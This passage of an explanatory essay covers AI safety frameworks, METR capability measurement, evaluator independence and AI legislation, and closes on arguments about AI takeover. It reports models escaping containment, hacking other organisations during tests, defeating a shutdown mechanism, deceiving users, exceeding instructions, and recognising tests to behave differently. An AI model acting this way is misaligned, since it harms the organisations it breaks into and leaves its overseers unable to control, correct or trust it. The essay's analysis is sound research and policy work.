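3. It tests its models for the ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as a feature the policies share, an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do.
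4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply the safeguards it listed.
5. If those safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back or stops developing it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

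The result led to several safeguards. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company now monitored everything Astra did, including its reasoning. Astra also had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI let more of its staff use it.

Anthropic's framework had a similar effect in May 2025. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including the constitutional classifiers it had already developed. This is good evidence that a framework can lead a company to prepare a safeguard before it needs one. But the developer writes the threshold, usually runs the tests and judges the result. A phrase like "many well-protected systems" also gives it a lot of discretion.

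### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table shows the main changes.

| Version | Date | Added | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels with set safeguards, and a pledge to pause if they were not ready | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separate standards for abilities and safeguards, with written reports on both | Promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model; some testing every three months became every six |
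| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research | Part of the level 3 requirement to protect models from theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and outside review of some reports | Pledge to pause whatever competitors did |

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy modelled its safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, and Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could do some work autonomously. Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

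Some of the later changes corrected rules that worked badly. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and a longer interval between tests gave its staff time to do them properly. The May 2025 change is harder to defend because Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

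Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the largest changes. Anthropic said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It thought a single company might be unable to meet the security requirements for the higher levels. It also argued that if it alone stopped developing models, less careful developers would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

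Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause regardless of its competitors after 29 months, as the pledge became more likely to require a sacrifice. The classifiers, the written reports and the people who run the tests all remained, so in this case the tools and skills lasted longer than the rule that was supposed to make the company use them.

### Should companies bind themselves?

Shah had argued against binding commitments before Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. One reason was that advice changes, as it did on whether to train models on writing about alignment. He also thought commitments don't work, because a company that wants to get out of one can. He gave the example of Anthropic's policy, which used the word "commit" often in its first version and weaker language in later ones. Shah approved of the change and thought the strong wording had been a mistake. Wiblin added a note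 to the interview that version 3.0 had mostly dropped the word, for related reasons.

Shah also argued more generally that a rule written before the evidence is available cannot adapt to it, so clever people under pressure will find a way round it. A rule strict enough to prevent that would be very burdensome to follow. Even a promise to share information with outside testers could backfire, since weapons-related tests produce dangerous knowledge and some testers may not keep it secure. Shah said he trusted Google's statements more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI because Google promises less. He may be right, but he works at Google, which may influence his view.

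He would rather have experts examine what companies actually do. Outside auditors were his first choice, and he also liked AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety. Its attention to detail impressed him, but one person ran it, perhaps half-time.

Wiblin made the case that commitments guard a company against future temptation and can help competitors slow down together. They also give outsiders something definite to demand, since the public has less reason than Shah to trust that he and his colleagues will act well. Shah said that his team at Google DeepMind is advisory and that the chief executive can overrule its recommendations, which he considers a healthy way to run a company. However, if neither a written rule nor the safety team can stop a launch, outsiders have to rely on the judgement of executives who are competing with other companies.

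When Anthropic dropped its pledge, Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, risk could keep rising gradually and never reach a point that caused alarm. Painter thought the change was understandable but a bad sign about how prepared the world was.

Shah is right that voluntary promises bind companies weakly, and Anthropic's policy illustrates this better now than when he cited it. But this weakness is also a reason to put the promises into law, so that companies cannot withdraw them. Lehane made much the same argument on OpenAI's behalf, writing that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calling for mandatory national requirements. Some laws already require frameworks, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to address its legal duties.

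### OpenAI's near miss

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into another company's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited this incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as evidence of growing risk. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened the isolation of its research systems and began rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 9 September Lehane listed stronger isolation among the improvements OpenAI had already made.

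Eleven days later, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a mechanism for shutting the model down had also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The two incidents were similar enough to suggest that the first round of fixes was incomplete. The second round went further. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

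OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for gaps in the containment. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public.

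These reviews address a weakness that METR identified in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves in training or while the company is using it internally. METR compared AI with nuclear technology, where developers have to take security measures long before anyone uses the product. Both of OpenAI's incidents happened before release. As with the helicopter route in Washington, the warning came before the event that led to the fix.

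OpenAI acted much faster than the American aviation authorities, though, announcing the ban on internet access 33 days after the September incident, whereas the FAA took 12 years to move the route. OpenAI owned the whole system and did not need anyone's agreement to change it. For the same reason, OpenAI also investigated its own incident, chose the remedies and decided when to start again, which is more than an airline can do after a crash.

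During the pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

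OpenAI gave up a planned product because of a test result, before the fault had harmed any customers. This is stronger evidence for the accumulation argument than the pause, because almost any company would stop and look for the gap after a model had got out. The decision is a little less impressive because OpenAI was already under scrutiny and another incident would have been very damaging. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

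The decision also fits a distinction that Shah made. He thinks most tests before a launch are not worthwhile, because they delay the release and so pressure the testers to hurry. Abilities grow smoothly enough between models that recent tests of the previous model usually suffice. But a model's tendency to misbehave depends on details of its final training and can change a lot from one model to the next. For example, a test of GPT-6 Astra would not have shown that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive.

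On the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI argued that developers should have to write safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run, and that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It called this aspirational, because new abilities emerging at each level make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. By November it was using safety cases and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

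### Can measurement keep up?

A framework works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached a threshold. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR has people with the right skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

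Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. A 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for 4 hours, or that it takes 4 hours to do the task.

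The longest time horizon among AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that the longest horizon among public models is up to 27 hours. At this newer rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

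The same researchers found that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the test tasks have become too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly everything in the test set, so too few hard tasks were left to locate its limit.

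Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone had tested a model. METR also measures some models late and skips others because it has limited staff, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

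The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time were recorded as twice its true length, for example, every horizon would double, but the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could still affect the trend, and nobody outside METR can check this without its data.

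A second difficulty is that computers cannot score some important abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the time horizon overstates how close models are to doing research alone. They also mean that evaluators will need more human judges, who are slow and expensive, just as models improve faster.

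Fast growth matters for safety frameworks because they rely on test results staying valid for a while. Google DeepMind sets its warning levels below the point where it thinks a model would be dangerous. Shah argued that this buffer lets a company rely on a month-old test. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by about 21% in a month, which a reasonable buffer should cover. It more than triples in six months, the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows between risk reports. Shah's argument therefore holds only for companies that test more often as progress gets faster or set their warning levels much lower.

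### How far evaluators depend on developers

An outside evaluator with only the finished model can miss a lot. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used the model's reasoning to check whether the model was deliberately doing badly. That check means little if training taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and only OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-5. METR therefore gave OpenAI a list of questions. The answers made METR more confident in its results, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), but it had to take OpenAI's word for them.

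Anthropic went further in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive information from what the team publishes.

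METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and a safety researcher might share it. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and which findings depended on them, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

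In September, before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends at Anthropic. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic's own standard says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money, but this would not exclude evaluators with friends there.

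The more serious objection is about authority. METR can look inside Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission, which Gyges says the company can withdraw at any time. Amodei had compared the new evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Wiblin and Shah had also discussed bank supervision as a model for AI, but bank supervisors have a legal right to examine a bank's records. Even the NTSB, which can only recommend changes to aviation rules, can investigate a crash without Boeing's permission.

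Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Six people with access to internal tools can learn much more than an evaluator who sends in a list of questions, and METR disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing. But if a developer can dismiss an evaluator, the evaluator's position is most at risk when it has found something the developer would rather keep quiet.

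## AI laws: what was passed, delayed and withdrawn

METR can examine Anthropic's work only as long as Anthropic allows it. The European Commission's AI Office has had a legal right since 2 August 2026 to demand information from the companies that develop the most powerful models. California and New York have passed narrower laws. The US federal government has withdrawn its own reporting rule and tried to override state laws, and Britain is seeking an international agreement before it legislates.

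### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. The European Parliament and national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to the Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later.

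Every developer of such a model has to document it, inform the companies that build products on it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires their developers to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it;
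- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

A code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year, turns these duties into procedures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that stays out has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The code sets these deadlines for a first incident report:

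| What the model led to | Days after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

Developers must submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep the records for at least five years. They must include data on near misses only if these seem connected to a serious incident, so a warning sign that never led to one could go unreported.

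The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. American pilots get more protection because they report to NASA, which cannot punish them, whereas AI developers report to the office that can investigate them.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for many high-risk uses were due to begin. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, says the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

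| Part of the Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | Kept, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Eight banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Kept |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Delayed 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| Duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Weakened to a duty to take supporting measures |
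| Direct rules for AI in machinery | Mostly removed, with similar rules to follow in machinery law |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | New bans on AI systems that make them, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office | New powers to inspect and fine companies over products they build on their own models |

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. Companies now have 12 to 16 more months to sell systems that qualify for this exemption.

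Critics disagree about what the EU got wrong. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postponed the problem. For transformative AI, the omnibus mattered less than its length suggests, because legislators did not change the duties or start date of the chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter is the part of the Act that deals with loss of control and help with weapons.

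### The first enforcement

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

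The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

By then the office had incidents to ask about. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and Anthropic's models had got into three other organisations during tests. Officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). This is modest evidence that a reporting duty works even before anyone can enforce it, though the companies must have known that the news would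 come out.

The Commission found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies further requests (Bot Mutiny (2026), *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that enforcement goes beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

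The Commission may not have the power to go that far in these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The text supports both answers. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, and the OpenAI model was unreleased. But Article 55 also requires developers to address risks that come from a model's development. If courts adopted the narrow reading, the Act would not cover either of OpenAI's model escapes in 2026.

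The office is also small. Before its powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. According to the open letter, the office also relies heavily on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

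### California and New York

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, to hire an outside auditor every year and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

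Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended a law requiring developers to disclose more. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

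New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
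| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes, published | Yes, published |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
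| Status | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Successive bills kept the duties to plan and report but dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release. New York also added an office in its Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing that when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI said it had complied. A developer can still loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

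California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify on either ground, although the European code explicitly lists cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

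### The US federal government

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Biden had relied on an existing national defence law instead of asking Congress for a new one, so Trump could end these requirements on his own. The American testing institute still exists, but it continues to need developers' permission to test their models.

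Trump's supporters then tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a draft federal law to override those laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so blocking the laws still requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

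In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress is probably less likely to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules, but Trump can veto what it passes.

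### Britain

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek a law covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, Britain had no such law. On 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

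Britain has therefore kept its AI Security Institute and its voluntary agreements with developers, but it has no legal duties to enforce. An international agreement could cover the leading developers, most of which are in other countries. The EU is also pursuing one, through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but it already has a law to use while it negotiates. Countries began work on a pandemic agreement in 2021 and still cannot sign it, which suggests that putting an international AI agreement first could leave Britain waiting for years.

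### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Take METR's estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and suppose that a rule takes 24 months from proposal to force:

24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

If the longest horizon was 2 hours when somebody proposed a rule, it would be about 200 hours when the rule took effect 24 months later. At the slower rate of 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would be about 22 hours. A 24-month wait is realistic, since California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53.

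Such a delay weakens fixed thresholds most. If the rule required an outside audit of every model with a horizon above 16 hours, the best models would pass that threshold after three doublings, or about 11 months. The rule would apply 13 months later, when the threshold would no longer separate unusually capable models from ordinary ones.

Thresholds for computing power can also miss dangerous models as developers learn to train good models with fewer calculations, much as Newsom warned. The 1852 limit on steamboat boiler pressure was also out of step with practice. The Commission can change its 10²⁵ threshold without a new Act. California officials will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

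Duties to report, test and keep records are much less likely to become outdated as models improve. A developer has to report a cyberattack by its model within five days whether the model's time horizon is 2 hours or 200. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art, so the duty changes as the methods do. This still depends on good tests being available, and METR is already running short of tasks that are hard enough. Five days could also be too long if models act much faster.

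### Should governments wait?

The AI Act provides some of the best evidence for waiting until harms are clear before regulating. Its drafters spent years working on AI systems but did not foresee in 2021 that general-purpose models would need their own chapter. Legislators then set a date for the high-risk rules before anyone had written the standards companies needed to comply with them, and later had to postpone it. Besides wasting money, a mistaken rule can lead safety staff to run the wrong tests and falsely reassure the public, as the steamboat inspections of 1838 did. It may also protect the large companies it was meant to control, because they can afford the paperwork more easily than their smaller rivals. People who lose years of medical or economic progress to an unnecessary rule are harmed too, although nobody can identify them.

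Supporters of early action reply that governments may not see clear harm unless somebody has to report it. American health officials had no power to restrict leaded petrol in 1925, and nobody had to pay for the research that would have revealed the damage. Regulators also need time to build authority. The AI Office could question more than 30 companies in August 2026 because legislators had passed the Act two years earlier and the office had since hired staff and agreed a code. If the EU had waited for the break-in at Hugging Face before proposing a law, and the process had taken 24 months, it would have gained those powers in the summer of 2028, when AI would be about 100 times further along METR's scale.

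These arguments are mostly about different kinds of rule. There is a strong case for delaying detailed technical requirements, because they depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. There is little reason to delay duties to report and powers to inspect, which impose a relatively small burden and produce the evidence that supporters of waiting want to see first. Powers granted early may still go unused or disappear, as those in Biden's order did, but a government without any can't act on a warning.

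The two sides disagree more deeply about the power to stop a model. SB 1047 would have created this power, and the EU has it but has not used it. If a regulator uses it before the harm is clear and turns out to be wrong, the public loses a useful product for a while. Waiting for proof is the better policy if people would still be able to correct the first serious failure.

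## Whether AI allows a second attempt

After a boiler explosion or a plane crash, engineers and officials were still there to find the cause and correct it. Critics of the accumulation argument think the worst AI failure would instead leave people without the power to correct anything. Most of these critics accept that researchers learn from weaker systems, but they doubt the lessons will be enough to get the first truly dangerous system right on the first attempt.

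### The objection in steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave the objection its best-known form in 2022. It runs like this:

1. Developers can safely test and correct an AI system only while it is unable to take over.
2. If AI keeps improving, some system will one day be able to take over if it tries. The first time this happens is the first critical try.
3. No test can safely reproduce that situation, and the system may behave differently in it, because resisting people would now work.
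4. If the system does take over, nobody can correct the fault that made it do so.
5. Its training therefore has to work in a situation where nobody could test it.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in giving AI systems safe aims.

Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they could try again after every failure. But he expects a deadline, because powerful chips are everywhere and knowledge of how to build AI spreads. He guessed that five other developers would become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A careful developer therefore couldn't make the world safe just by holding its own system back.

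In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they call for a worldwide halt. The five steps imply only that a failure would be final, not that it is likely.

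Hardly anyone disputes that a successful AI takeover would be permanent. People disagree about whether any AI system has to be in a position to attempt one, and about how far a system in that position would depart from the behaviour developers had seen in tests.

### How trial and error can fail

Wentworth gives a wider range of reasons to distrust iteration in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He reasons that if people can solve alignment by trial and error, they will probably survive, so safety work should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. Other writers had already discussed two causes of failure: a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive people. Besides his charge that training on human feedback hides faults, Wentworth describes several causes that require neither:

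- *Nobody asks the right question.* Someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works, and the plans spread online. Testing it as a generator doesn't reveal that it is easy to turn into a bomb, and the model never mentions this because nobody asked.
- *Nobody can check the answer.* A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder, which looks like a strange ritual with dung. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another claims that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and trying the recipe could kill him.
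- *The harm takes decades to appear,* as it did with leaded petrol. Wentworth adds that slow harm can also make people worse at responding to it, since lead lowered intelligence.
- *People measure the wrong thing.* In an example Wentworth takes from Christiano, trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't show whether voting for Alice would help to create the society Bob wants.

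These are good reasons to expect AI to cause harm that nobody foresaw, but they don't by themselves rule out a second attempt. A failure rules one out only if the people who discover it have lost the power to act. People were able to take the lead out of petrol eventually. The first garage-built bomb would alert everyone to the danger of the fusion design, but by then nobody could withdraw the plans.

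### Models that recognise tests

The objection assumes that an AI system may behave differently once it can take over. This is more likely if the system can tell tests from real use. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have repeatedly reported that advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 5, often can. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

A model can detect a test from small clues. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that writes a test for deception and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also note that models can work out who wrote a text from traces that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check.

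If a model can recognise tests, its good results are weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. It may do so, but the results would look the same if it were behaving well only for the test. Developers have an advantage because they can stage many fake opportunities to take over. A system waiting for a real one would have to tell the difference, and a wrong guess would expose it. More capable systems would probably guess better, so this advantage is likely to shrink as AI improves.

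Yudkowsky expected superintelligent systems to pretend to be more aligned than they were. Researchers have already seen milder forms of deception in much weaker models, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of such deception. This supports Shah's expectation that people would notice attempts at deception before a catastrophe.

But Yudkowsky also guessed that deception would begin about midway through the series of problems that superintelligence brings. If so, researchers would be looking for about half of those problems in systems that might already be hiding things.

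### Whether there has to be a first critical try

Carlsmith examines what a first critical try is and when people could avoid one. Any action is a critical try in some sense if it rests on an assumption that would be fatal if wrong. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water, for example, assumes that nobody has poisoned it, and gets no second attempt if that is wrong. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Having a single attempt is therefore alarming only when failure is reasonably likely.

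People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They did so with the moon landing by practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that practice conditions may not be similar enough, which is a separate problem from having only one attempt.

He distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take over if they chose to, and considers how easily people could avoid each one.

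| What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects for avoiding this situation |
|---|---|
| One AI system acts alone | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single system |
| Several systems act together | Harder, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others, though preventing secret communication would help |
| Many systems seek power within a short period, without a common plan | Harder still, because cutting off communication wouldn't be enough |
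| Many systems seek power over a long period, without a common plan | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no single system can ever take over. This is a serious reply to Yudkowsky because it treats the first critical try as something people can partly prevent. It is less reassuring if most systems are copies of a few models, since copies share faults and may make the same choice at the same time.

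The two escapes of OpenAI models in 2026 were about two months apart. That gave people time to regain control, but time helps only if the fixes work, and those made after the first escape didn't prevent the second.

### Whether gradual progress gives more attempts

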